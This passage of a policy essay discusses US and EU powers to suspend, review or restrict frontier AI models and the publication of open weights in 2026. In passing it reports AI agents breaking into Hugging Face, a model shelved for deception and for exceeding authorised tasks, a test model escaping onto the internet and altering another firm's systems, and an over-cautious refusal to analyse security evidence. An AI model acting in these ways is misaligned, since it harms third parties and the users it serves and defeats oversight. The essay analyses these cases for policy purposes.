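Anthropic then tested whether Fable had done anything that other models could not. Three less capable models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic ran these tests itself and wanted to make Fable available again, but anyone who has Amazon's report can easily repeat them.

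Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June a second letter let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos again, including foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Mythos came back first even though it had fewer safeguards. That order would make sense if the government cared mainly about who was using the model, because officials could check a short list of American organisations but not Fable's customers around the world.

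### The legal grounds and a customer's lawsuit

The department had used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop chips and chip-making equipment from reaching particular Chinese buyers. No earlier letter had been as broad as this one. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the letter's two legal grounds and doubts about both.

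The first ground was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The Act defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, but the letter did not identify the item. Commerce had never treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

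The letter also treated using the model over the internet as an export, contrary to the department's long-standing view of cloud services. The Remote Access Security Act, still before Congress, would have been largely unnecessary if the department already had the power to restrict such use.

The second ground was a regulation against exports that might reach foreign military-intelligence services. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the government some factual basis for concern. But the regulation applies to particular countries, including China and Russia, while the letter also applied to Canadians.

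Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company whose software for lawyers depends on Claude, filed a lawsuit in federal court in Washington on 23 June. The case centred on Canadians, because some of Legion's developers are Canadians working from Canada. Legion argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act and the law on international economic emergencies, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The complaint calls the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", as quoted in The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion argued that AI moves too fast for a company to catch up after a suspension.

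Legion dropped the case after access returned. In Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), one of its lawyers said the case had been about whether an agency can "shut off commercial AI infrastructure without warning, without evidence, and without process". No judge ruled on that question, so the Commerce Department could try the same thing again. The next company to get such a letter would know little more about its rights than Anthropic did.

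### What changed before access returned

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time and passes the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, examined both the new safeguards and those in place when the department ordered the suspension, and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

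The government gained more from Anthropic's other promises. For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, the company will give officials earlier access to them and their safeguards, and will assign staff to work alongside government testers. It will also tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and set aside computing power for government research. Lutnick wrote on X that the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests, as Bove (2026) reported in Fortune. That aim is much broader than fixing a jailbreak, and nobody has published a test for it.

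Anthropic also began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would rate each jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, the June finding would score very low on the first measure. Companies that write their own scale may make it lenient. But even with a rough scale, officials would have to explain why a particular finding justified withdrawing a product.

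### What the order could reach

The government needed only one letter to take a released model offline worldwide, because the company that received it controlled the weights. The government did not have to find any users or ask another country for help. A similar letter could not have withdrawn Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, one of the models that reproduced the exploit, because it is open-weight.

The order did much less to interrupt AI research. It did not bar Anthropic's American staff from using the models, so they could apparently have kept using them to develop a successor. Their foreign colleagues lost access, which may have slowed the work. A government that wanted to interrupt self-improvement would need an order that restricted the company's internal use of the model.

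The suspension also interrupted safety testing. The UK's AI Security Institute had been evaluating the models and lost access along with everyone else.

### The cost in trust

Customers learned that the government could take away an American model without notice. In *Anthropic's Fable model is back* (2026), the journalist Jeremy Kahn argued that lifting the controls could not undo this damage. Businesses now had reason to keep a backup for anything essential, a view Kahn found especially common in Europe. Many more American companies were also talking about open-weight models, which no developer can switch off.

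The most capable open-weight models are Chinese. A company that runs one on its own servers can keep its data away from China, but using the model may still damage the company's reputation, and the US government could later forbid American firms to use such models.

Kahn describes what businesses were saying, and some may have talked about switching without doing it, so it is hard to know how many customers Anthropic lost. But each time a government withdraws a hosted model, it gives customers a reason to prefer models that it can't withdraw. Officials could weaken this incentive by explaining in advance what would lead to a suspension and how long one could last.

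### The voluntary review

The government already had a plan for a more orderly process. In late May, President Trump abruptly postponed signing an AI executive order. On 2 June, ten days before the letter, he signed a nearly identical version as Executive Order 14409 (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). The order gave agencies 60 days to set up a review of models with advanced hacking abilities (White House, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*).

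A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using a classified test. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval for new models.

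The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) expected participation to become less voluntary over time, because companies that stay out may face informal pressure once their competitors take part. Similarly, Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) says that the order has no penalty for staying out, but that a company that does so could find it harder to win government contracts or to become a trusted partner for other developers' models.

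Events confirmed this within a month. In late June, according to the German broadcaster DW, the government asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. OpenAI did so while the review was still being designed. Kahn calls the result a licensing regime that the government officially denies having.

The administration finished designing the review at the start of August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026) reports that representatives of more than ten companies went to the White House on 4 August to discuss it. Officials told them that open-weight models would be exempt for now, and confirmed that only the companies present would see the details. According to the same article, the White House had not put any one department or official in charge of AI oversight. Five Democratic senators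 had written before the meeting to ask what standards officials were using.

The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). By then a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups was calling for its publication. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) pointed out that the companies that had read the rules were the big ones and open-source developers had largely missed the preview.

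Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, since a developer could otherwise train a model to do badly on them. The case for keeping the procedure secret as well seems weaker. In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) was still asking for public criteria for trusted partners. It also objected that the NSA both sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it, which leaves no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposed that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models and that the government keep the final decision.

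If the concern is self-improvement, the review is also too narrow, because it tests only hacking ability. It could miss a model that was exceptionally good at AI research but no better than others at breaking into computers. The review also takes place shortly before release, which may be too late to affect how the developer uses the model internally.

### Proposals for a permanent process

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the government to test frontier models somewhat as it tests aircraft, with the power to block those that fail. Tests would be mandatory and include independent assessment. Aviation regulators approve a design before it carries passengers, and can ground it later if it proves unsafe. The June case suggests AI regulators would need both powers. Anthropic, outside firms and the American and British governments spent thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards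 before launch, yet Amazon's report still led to a suspension three days after launch.

AI testing lacks the kind of standards that aviation has developed from decades of crash investigations. AI companies haven't yet agreed, for example, on how to grade a jailbreak. A developer can also change a hosted model every week, whereas an approved aircraft stays much the same. Independent certification is difficult even in aviation. American regulators let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, which regulators around the world grounded in 2019 after two crashes.

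A House bill would address emergencies. Its sponsors unveiled it in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and it would authorise the government to shut down or restrict risky AI models, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*. Such a "kill switch" is practical for a hosted model, as the June letter showed. The bill's main advantage over that letter is that it would give officials clear legal authority, so they would not have to stretch export rules to cover a domestic safety problem.

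Anthropic has said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". On 16 October, Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and evaluators would not need a licence. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) that safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

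The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic had earlier opposed replacing state laws with weaker federal ones. The company said it would rewrite the wording, which it called "not precise enough".

The court standard would have protected Anthropic in June, since Haiku 4.5 could reproduce the finding, which hardly pointed to an imminent catastrophe. But the standard seems too strict for self-improvement. A model that helps build a more capable successor may never pose an imminent risk, even if the process as a whole is very dangerous. Officials might be unable to prove their case until the danger came from the next model instead, which could be much harder to control.

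The other large developers want less government control. Google has proposed an independent body, with industry support and federal oversight, to verify voluntary audits. OpenAI favours a single national standard in place of state laws, and hopes that a few states will first pass similar laws for Congress to adopt. Amodei has warned that AI could change enormously in the years it takes Congress to pass a law, which is an argument for giving officials some temporary power until then.

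### Speed, due process and political misuse

Speed is the best argument for letting officials act without going to court first. If a hosted model is helping people attack hospitals, every day spent arguing in court adds victims. A mistaken suspension is also easier to reverse than a mistaken release, because the developer can switch the model back on. Legion answers that its customers won't wait. For a small company that depends on one model, three weeks offline may do permanent damage even if the service comes back unchanged.

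Courts can correct abuses, but the suspension ended before any judge ruled on it. Legion sued 11 days after the letter, and the government lifted the controls a week later. A law could, for example, let an agency suspend a model immediately if it gave written reasons, but end the suspension after two weeks unless a judge extended it. Similarly, a temporary restraining order that an American court grants without hearing the other side normally expires within 14 days. Under a two-week limit, the Commerce Department would have had to show a judge its evidence against Fable by 26 June.

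Secrecy makes it hard to know whether politics influenced the June order. In February the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. President Trump had also told federal agencies to stop using Claude. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported that a federal judge found the Pentagon's measures unlawful in August. A narrower case was still pending in another court.

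That ruling shows that part of the same administration was willing to misuse national-security powers against the same company. It doesn't prove that the June letter was retaliation, because it concerned a different department and different legal powers. Amazon's report also gave officials a separate reason to act, and they restricted OpenAI's model soon afterwards. Given the ruling, though, anyone designing a permanent power to block models should assume that some future official will want to use it against a critic. Published criteria and written reasons would make such misuse harder to hide and would slow decisions very little.

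Officials could also play favourites without blocking anyone, because they help choose the trusted partners who get valuable early access to the best model.

### OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

Opponents of mandatory testing can point to a company that stopped a release itself. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks users had authorised. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

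This is evidence of restraint, because OpenAI gave up a planned flagship release in a very competitive market when no law required it to. It also acted on tests for deception, which the government's review of hacking abilities might not have covered.

However, OpenAI had commercial reasons to hold the model back. Customers don't want an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, and the Hugging Face break-in had recently shown how such behaviour could harm the company. The decision is therefore weak evidence of what a company would do with a model that was reliable and profitable but dangerous to outsiders. The delay was also short, because OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

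OpenAI also wrote the standard, ran the tests and judged the results, so outsiders know about the model that failed but not how close other models came to failing. A company that decides not to sell a model can still use it to develop the next one.

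## Rules on whether a model's weights may be published

OpenAI could shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, and the Commerce Department could force Fable 5 offline, because in each case one company held all the weights. Once a model's weights are published, no single decision like these can cover every copy. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call publication "one-directional". A developer can also fix a flaw in a hosted model for everyone, while a fix for a published model reaches only the people who install it.

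### The release of Kimi K3

Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3 over the internet on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. For those eleven days, K3 was an ordinary hosted model. The Chinese government could have stopped Moonshot from publishing the weights with a single order, but the American government had nobody to whom it could give such an order.

With 2.8 trillion parameters, K3 was the largest open-weight model so far, as Feng reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (2026). Its files take up 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. They fit on one ordinary storage drive, and a connection of one gigabit per second can download them in about three and a half hours:

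1.56 × 10^12 bytes × 8 ÷ 10^9 = 12,480 seconds

Running K3 takes far more equipment. The weights alone would fill the memory of about 20 H100 chips, so most people will use the model through a company that hosts it. On the day Moonshot published the weights, seven providers were offering K3 on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models.

*Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that independent measures put K3 within one generation of the American frontier. It was further behind in hacking. The British and American government testing centres tested it while it was still a hosted model and published their results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached 28.5. GLM-5.2, until then the best model at hacking among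 those with published weights, reached step 11. K3 finished the attack in one attempt out of ten, compared with six or seven for the two best hosted models. The network had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a way in, so a real company would be harder to attack. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

American officials had a fairly good idea of what K3 could do four days before anyone could download it, but they had no law that let them act on that knowledge. On 22 July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said Moonshot had built K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable on a large scale and had used export-controlled Nvidia servers in Thailand. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then raised the possibility of sanctions and of adding companies to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to them. Moonshot denied the distillation. The AI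 researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted in Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026), thought Fable had come out too late to have had much effect on K3.

Even if Kratsios was right, export controls and sanctions are poorly suited to a model that anyone can download for free, as *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) explains. Putting Moonshot on the Entity List would limit what Americans could sell to it, but would not stop them from downloading K3. Export rules generally exclude software that is freely available. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which underlies most American sanctions, exempts "informational materials", and courts relied on that exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. A new law would also face the unsettled question of whether weights count as speech, which *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model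 Weights* (Vagle, 2026) discusses. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by October the government had still not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation.

K3's licence may still give the government one way to intervene. It lets people copy and modify the files, but a business that sells access to models must first sign an agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over twelve months. Interconnected, a newsletter, points out that such an agreement creates a legal tie between the business and a Chinese company, which a download alone does not. Sanctions law is designed for dealings of that kind. But Moonshot requires the agreement only because it wanted to be paid, and the government would have no contract to regulate if a developer asked for nothing.

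### The dispute of July 2026

Companies that build on open models took the US government's threats seriously. On 24 July, 25 organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, signed an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). By 2 August it had 235 signatories (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026).

The letter argues that open weights have four main benefits. They let start-ups, universities and public bodies build on an advanced model without training one or paying frontier prices for every small task. They create competition among developers and among the cloud and chip companies that serve them. They give customers control over their own data and protect them from being locked in to one supplier, a worry that the suspension of Fable had made much more concrete a month earlier. They also help people who defend computer systems, who need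 models comparable to the ones attackers use. The letter lists "self-improving models" among the things organisations could own, so the signatories evidently saw some form of self-improvement as a selling point.

The letter admits that developers can't control weights after releasing them and that modified versions are hard to trace. It concludes that governments should avoid "premature restrictions" and instead fund computing and shared training resources. Many signatories have a financial interest in these policies, most obviously Nvidia, which sells chips to whoever runs the models.

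Events that summer gave the defence argument some support. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents, an American hosted model refused to analyse the evidence because the request looked like hacking, so the company ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers instead. A hosted model with special access for security teams might also have worked, but Hugging Face would have had to arrange that access before the break-in and send the evidence to another company. Attackers benefited from open-source AI too. In August, researchers at the security company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

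Dario Amodei replied to the letter on 27 July in a post for Anthropic, which had not signed it. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous abilities "a public good". He argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would protect Anthropic from competition but do little for safety, because the people likely to attack hospitals or build weapons are not legitimate American businesses. He asked for tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, whether open or closed.

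Amodei disputed the letter's claim about defence, arguing that an engineered virus would have a head start over any vaccine. He thought that tests should settle such questions before release. This seems right, because defence is probably easier in some fields than in others. A software company, for instance, can send a fix to millions of computers in a day.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that critics, including White House adviser David Sacks, accused Anthropic of using safety to defend its business. The accusation may be partly true, but it doesn't affect whether tests are a good idea. OpenAI and Google also earn most of their AI revenue from hosted models, and they signed the letter.

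Hess (2026) reported in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the Trump administration had exempted American open-weight models from its voluntary review. This exemption was almost the reverse of what Amodei had asked for. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) illustrates the oddity of the exemption with two versions of Meta's model Muse Spark. During a security test, version 1.1, a hosted model, got onto the internet through a mistake by the testing company and altered another firm's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2. Under the exemption, the government would review hosted models like version 1.1 but not open-weight models like version 1.2, even though Meta can withdraw only the hosted ones.

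Stout would regulate conduct instead of models, and would make the company that provides access to a model legally responsible for stopping abuse. That company can see new accounts, payments and suspicious patterns of requests long before a regulator can. This approach works well against distillation, which happens through a provider's service, and against ordinary misuse of K3 while most users need a host. It doesn't work against someone who runs a copy on private hardware, because no provider can see what that person does. Criminal law still applies to them, but usually only after the damage is done.

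Stout also warns that banning open models would give a few American firms "a legally protected moat". According to The Week's *AI*, a coalition of 200 smaller technology companies similarly argued that restrictions would weaken start-ups without stopping the models from spreading. This is a good objection to a ban on using open models, but a much weaker one to a test that applies only to frontier models, because any company that can afford to train one can afford to have it tested. The harder case is a small firm that fine-tunes someone else's published frontier model and wants to publish the result. A rule could exempt such firms unless their changes added a dangerous ability, but someone would have to check for that.

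### What publication adds

Everyone accepts that some published models can do harm, but they disagree about how much of that harm would have happened anyway. The usual way to settle this is a marginal-risk test, which compares the harm people could do if the developer published the model with the harm they could already do using everything else available. Tse and colleagues consider the added risk minimal if a model only repeats what cheap and accessible tools can do.

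Much of the public evidence doesn't answer this question. MacCarthy describes how a researcher at CivAI, a non-profit, asked an open-weight model without safeguards how to make poliovirus in order to start a pandemic, and the model answered. This shows that the safeguards were gone, but not that the answer was correct or went beyond what someone could find in a library.

This rough example uses K3's hacking results and assumes 1,000 attempts to break into networks as weak as the one in the government test. With K3, one attempt in ten succeeds, so attackers would break in 100 times. The best hosted model succeeds seven times in ten, but if its safeguards stopped 99 of every 100 attempts, attackers using it would break in 1,000 × 0.7 × 0.01 = 7 times. The example treats GLM-5.2's success rate as zero and assumes that attackers always use the best tool they can get. Each row of the table continues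 from the one above.

| What has changed | Break-ins without K3 | Break-ins with K3 | Added by publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 7 | 100 | 93 |
| Hosted models now succeed 95% of the time | about 10 | 100 | about 90 |
| A jailbreak gets one attempt in five past the safeguards | 190 | 190 | 0 |
| Developers block the jailbreak, and defenders secure four networks in five | about 2 | 20 | about 18 |
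| Another developer publishes a model as good as K3 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The inputs are rough, since one success in ten attempts is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to over 40%, and the figure for safeguards is an assumption. But the example shows why the choice of comparison matters. Better hosted models reduce the marginal risk of publishing K3 only if attackers can get at their abilities, so good safeguards on hosted models make it more dangerous to publish an equally capable model. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the most those models could do. That was the right way to measure ability, but a regulator who used the same figures to judge marginal risk would see that K3 succeeds far less often than models already on sale, and would approve publication too easily.

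Better defences reduce the risk more dependably because they work whichever model the attacker has. They are also a reason to delay publication. If defenders can secure four-fifths of the networks in three months, waiting that long would prevent about four-fifths of the added break-ins.

The last row shows how a series of seemingly harmless decisions can add up to a large risk. Once one developer has published a model, the next can truthfully say that an equal model adds no risk and a slightly better one adds only a little. K3 got six steps further than GLM-5.2 in the simulated attack, and the best hosted models got 17.5 steps further than GLM-5.2. Three releases that each improved as much as K3 did would close that gap, and each could pass a test that compared it only with the one before. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review the cumulative trend. A regulator could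 also compare every model with what was available on a fixed date. That would detect the gradual increase, but it would sometimes block a model when blocking it no longer did any good. The most important decision is therefore whether to allow publication of the first model to reach a dangerous ability.

Tse and colleagues also want developers to test the most dangerous version of a model that a skilled outsider could make by fine-tuning, because versions without safeguards will appear soon after the model is published. OpenAI did something like this before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025. The larger version of gpt-oss scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best hosted model on practical biology questions relevant to weapons, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Other open-weight models, including DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's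 Kimi K2, did about as well. OpenAI published the model even though it concluded that doing so could add some new ability in biology.

If a model fails such a test, its developer has few good remedies. Refusals trained into a finished model often disappear after a few steps of fine-tuning. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data gives much longer-lasting protection, because the model has no hidden knowledge for fine-tuning to bring back. Tse and colleagues call filtering one of the most durable defences available, but someone can still supply the missing material in a prompt. Filtering also suits biology better than hacking, since a model can hardly learn to write secure software without learning what insecure software looks like.

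The test gives a different result for AI research. Hosted models refuse requests about viruses but routinely help customers write training code, so publication gives a would-be AI researcher less that is new. It does let the researcher fine-tune the model in any way, and it ensures that nobody can withdraw the model. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that publication makes it worse. A government worried about self-improvement would therefore have to add its own tests.

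### American rules, proposed and repealed

The US government first examined these choices in detail in 2024, when the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, considered three approaches. The first was to restrict access to model weights. NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* describes options including a ban on wide distribution, export controls, licences for people who receive weights, and compulsory staged release. The second was to monitor open models for unacceptable risk and build the ability to respond. The third was to accept openness or promote it, for example through subsidies and government purchasing.

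NTIA thought that restrictions could make it harder to design biological weapons, but could also slow safety research and push investment abroad. It also noted that rules based on size would miss some harmful models, because people were making sexual abuse imagery with published image models far smaller than the 10 billion parameters that defined the class of models under study. NTIA recommended the second approach. That was reasonable in 2024, when published models were much weaker, and it gave the government time to hire experts. But the experts would mostly be studying models that were already public, so if they found an unacceptable risk in one, only the harder responses would still be possible.

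The Commerce Department's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, now repealed, was the first American attempt to control weights directly. BIS, the department's export-control office, required licences to export the weights of certain advanced closed models. The threshold was 10^26 training operations, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. The rule did not control weights that anyone could freely obtain, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*. BIS left them out because it judged that the benefits of publication outweighed the risks for the time being.

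Under the rule, a company could have needed a licence to send its weights privately to a data centre abroad, but not to put the same file on a public website. The rule also exempted closed models weaker than the best published one, because BIS reasoned that nobody would steal a model when a better one was free. Every strong open release, including a Chinese one, would therefore have reduced the number of models under control. If the rule had still been in force in July 2026, K3 would have exempted every weaker closed model.

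### Europe's exemption for open models

The EU AI Act doesn't require permission to publish weights either, but it treats the largest published models differently from the rest. Developers of general-purpose models must normally prepare technical documentation for regulators and instructions for companies that build on the model. The Act waives both duties if the model has a free and open-source licence and the developer publishes the weights and information about the model's design and use. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

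The waiver does not cover models that pose systemic risk, so a developer above the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations has the full set of duties whether or not it publishes the weights. K3 is probably in this group. It uses 104 billion of its parameters for each token, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, so the formula C = 6 × N × D gives the amount of text at which its training would pass the threshold:

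10^25 ÷ (6 × 1.04 × 10^11) ≈ 1.6 × 10^13

That is 16 trillion tokens, an ordinary amount for a frontier model. K3 might not qualify for the waiver in any case, because a licence doesn't count as open-source under the European Commission's guidelines if it requires some commercial users to obtain a separate one.

Some of the duties fit a published model badly. Protecting the weights against theft is pointless once anyone can download them, and a developer can't report an incident it can't see. The duties that take effect before release, such as testing and reducing risk, still make sense. A developer that had to show its model was acceptable even without safeguards would have a strong reason to filter its training data. If the Commission enforced those duties before release, the Act could work almost like a rule on publication, although the Commission's power to order a recall would do little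 once the weights were public.

### Staged release

Staged release is the mildest restriction on publication, and developers already use it. A developer first gives a few vetted partners access, then sells the model as a hosted service, and publishes the weights only if nothing serious has gone wrong. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends a tiered version in which developers base each release decision on demonstrated safety and the context of use.

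In August 2026, Z.ai announced that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. GLM-5.3 had scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, which was higher than Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Security partners used the model first, in controlled settings. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a safety organisation, believed no Chinese company had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Tse and colleagues present the release as a good example, but several of them work for Z.ai.

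Two weeks is a short head start, given that Z.ai said its models had found more than 2,400 flaws in open-source software, over 1,000 of them serious, and that volunteers maintain much of that software. A government could set a longer minimum period between hosted release and publication. Officials could probably use that period well, since UK AISI and CAISI had useful results from their K3 tests within a week. But the way Moonshot hosted K3 limited them to a small selection of tests, and testers can't test the dangerous versions properly without the weights. A government that sets a minimum period should therefore also require developers to give official testers the weights before publishing them.

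Delay is also the easiest restriction to defend if the tests turn out to be wrong. A company that waits three months unnecessarily loses some customers and goodwill, but waiting longer next time can't make up for publishing a dangerous model too early.

### If other countries keep publishing

One objection to all of these rules is that a country can only stop its own developers. NTIA warned in 2024 that the risks would persist regardless of US policy if other countries able to build such models did not restrict them. For example, a ban on American publication in July 2026 would have removed K3's American competitors but left every copy of K3 in place. Another article in Just Security argues that ending American open-weight development would shift the world towards Chinese models without slowing China.

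This objection is decisive against a purely national ban, at least while the best published models come from other countries. Such a ban can at most delay a dangerous ability until a foreign developer publishes a model that has it. The objection is weaker against testing. A test blocks only the models that fail, so a country gives up much less if others don't follow, and the results are useful to defenders even when a foreign developer publishes such a model.

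Amodei concedes that testing would have to be global to be effective and that the Chinese Communist Party would have to agree to it. Amodei thinks such agreement may be possible on biological weapons, because China has as much to fear from an engineered pandemic as anyone. MacCarthy would use access to the American market as leverage by requiring every model, foreign or domestic, to pass the same tests. Exempting open models would give up that leverage. Just Security's article on Chinese models notes that China already makes developers, including American ones, submit their models for review before offering them to the Chinese public. That review mainly covers political content, but it means testing before release would not be a new idea in Beijing. The article favors testing by a neutral international body.

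Other evidence also supports this, though not very strongly. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that in July Beijing was apparently considering its own export restrictions on AI technology, including open-weight models. That month, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research. But none of the commitments the two governments reported after their autumn talks mentions publication or testing.

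An agreement on publication would be easier to reach than the word "global" suggests. It would need only the few countries whose companies can train a frontier model, as long as training one requires a giant data centre. In Conitzer's terms, it would also look more like a Stag Hunt, in which trust may be enough, than a Prisoner's Dilemma, because once one country has published a model, a second equal model adds little danger. Governments wouldn't need inspectors to check compliance, since nobody can publish a model in secret. But a breach couldn't be undone. If a country exceeds a limit on missiles, the other side can still demand that it dismantle the extra ones, but a country that regretted allowing a model's publication could not get the copies back.

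## What can be recalled or restricted once copies exist

A model can leave its developer's control in three ways. The developer can publish the weights, someone can leak or steal them, or a competitor can train its own model on the original's answers, which is called distillation. The first two give other people exact copies, while distillation produces a different and usually weaker model. Nobody can reliably recall any of these, so most useful government action has to happen before the model gets out or very soon afterwards.

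### Leaked and stolen weights

The best-known leak was of LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters. Meta announced it on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a torrent of the files on the forum 4chan. People who download a torrent also pass pieces of the files to one another, so there is no central server to shut down. Meta sent takedown requests to websites that hosted the weights. In March it also complained to GitHub, a site for sharing code, which removed a program for downloading the weights. The torrent kept working, and programmers had already got the smallest version running on laptops.

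In June two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta to ask about the leak. In July Meta published the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to use, and then had little reason to chase copies of the old one. The episode is therefore only moderate evidence about what a recall could achieve. Meta was defending its access conditions for a fairly weak model, and no government tried to help. Officials frightened of a model would probably remove more copies, but they too would start without knowing who had them.

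Theft is worse for the developer, because the thief may get a model that nobody had prepared for publication. Toner (2026) estimated in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that the file for a leading model takes up several terabytes, which makes stealing it difficult but possible. A thief would get the model's abilities without needing the team, the months of research or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into it, and could modify the model freely.

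The thefts Toner described involved other secrets. In 2023 an attacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and took details of how the company develops its technology. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google employee, of stealing confidential information in 2022 and 2023, much of it about AI chips. In April hackers took four terabytes from Mercor, which supplies training data to AI companies. Mercor was probably easier to steal from than a frontier developer, but the theft shows that criminals can take that much data. Ding's conviction may deter others, though it came more than two years after the thefts, and a conviction can't recover information that has already been passed on.

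### How fast copies spread and how many survive

Developers often compress a finished model by storing each parameter in 4 bits, at some cost in quality. A model with a trillion parameters then takes up

10^12 × 4 ÷ 8 = 5 × 10^11 bytes

or 500 gigabytes. Sending it over a connection of 1 gigabit per second takes

4 × 10^12 bits ÷ 10^9 bits per second = 4,000 seconds

or about 67 minutes. At 16 bits per parameter, the same model takes up 2 terabytes and needs about four and a half hours.

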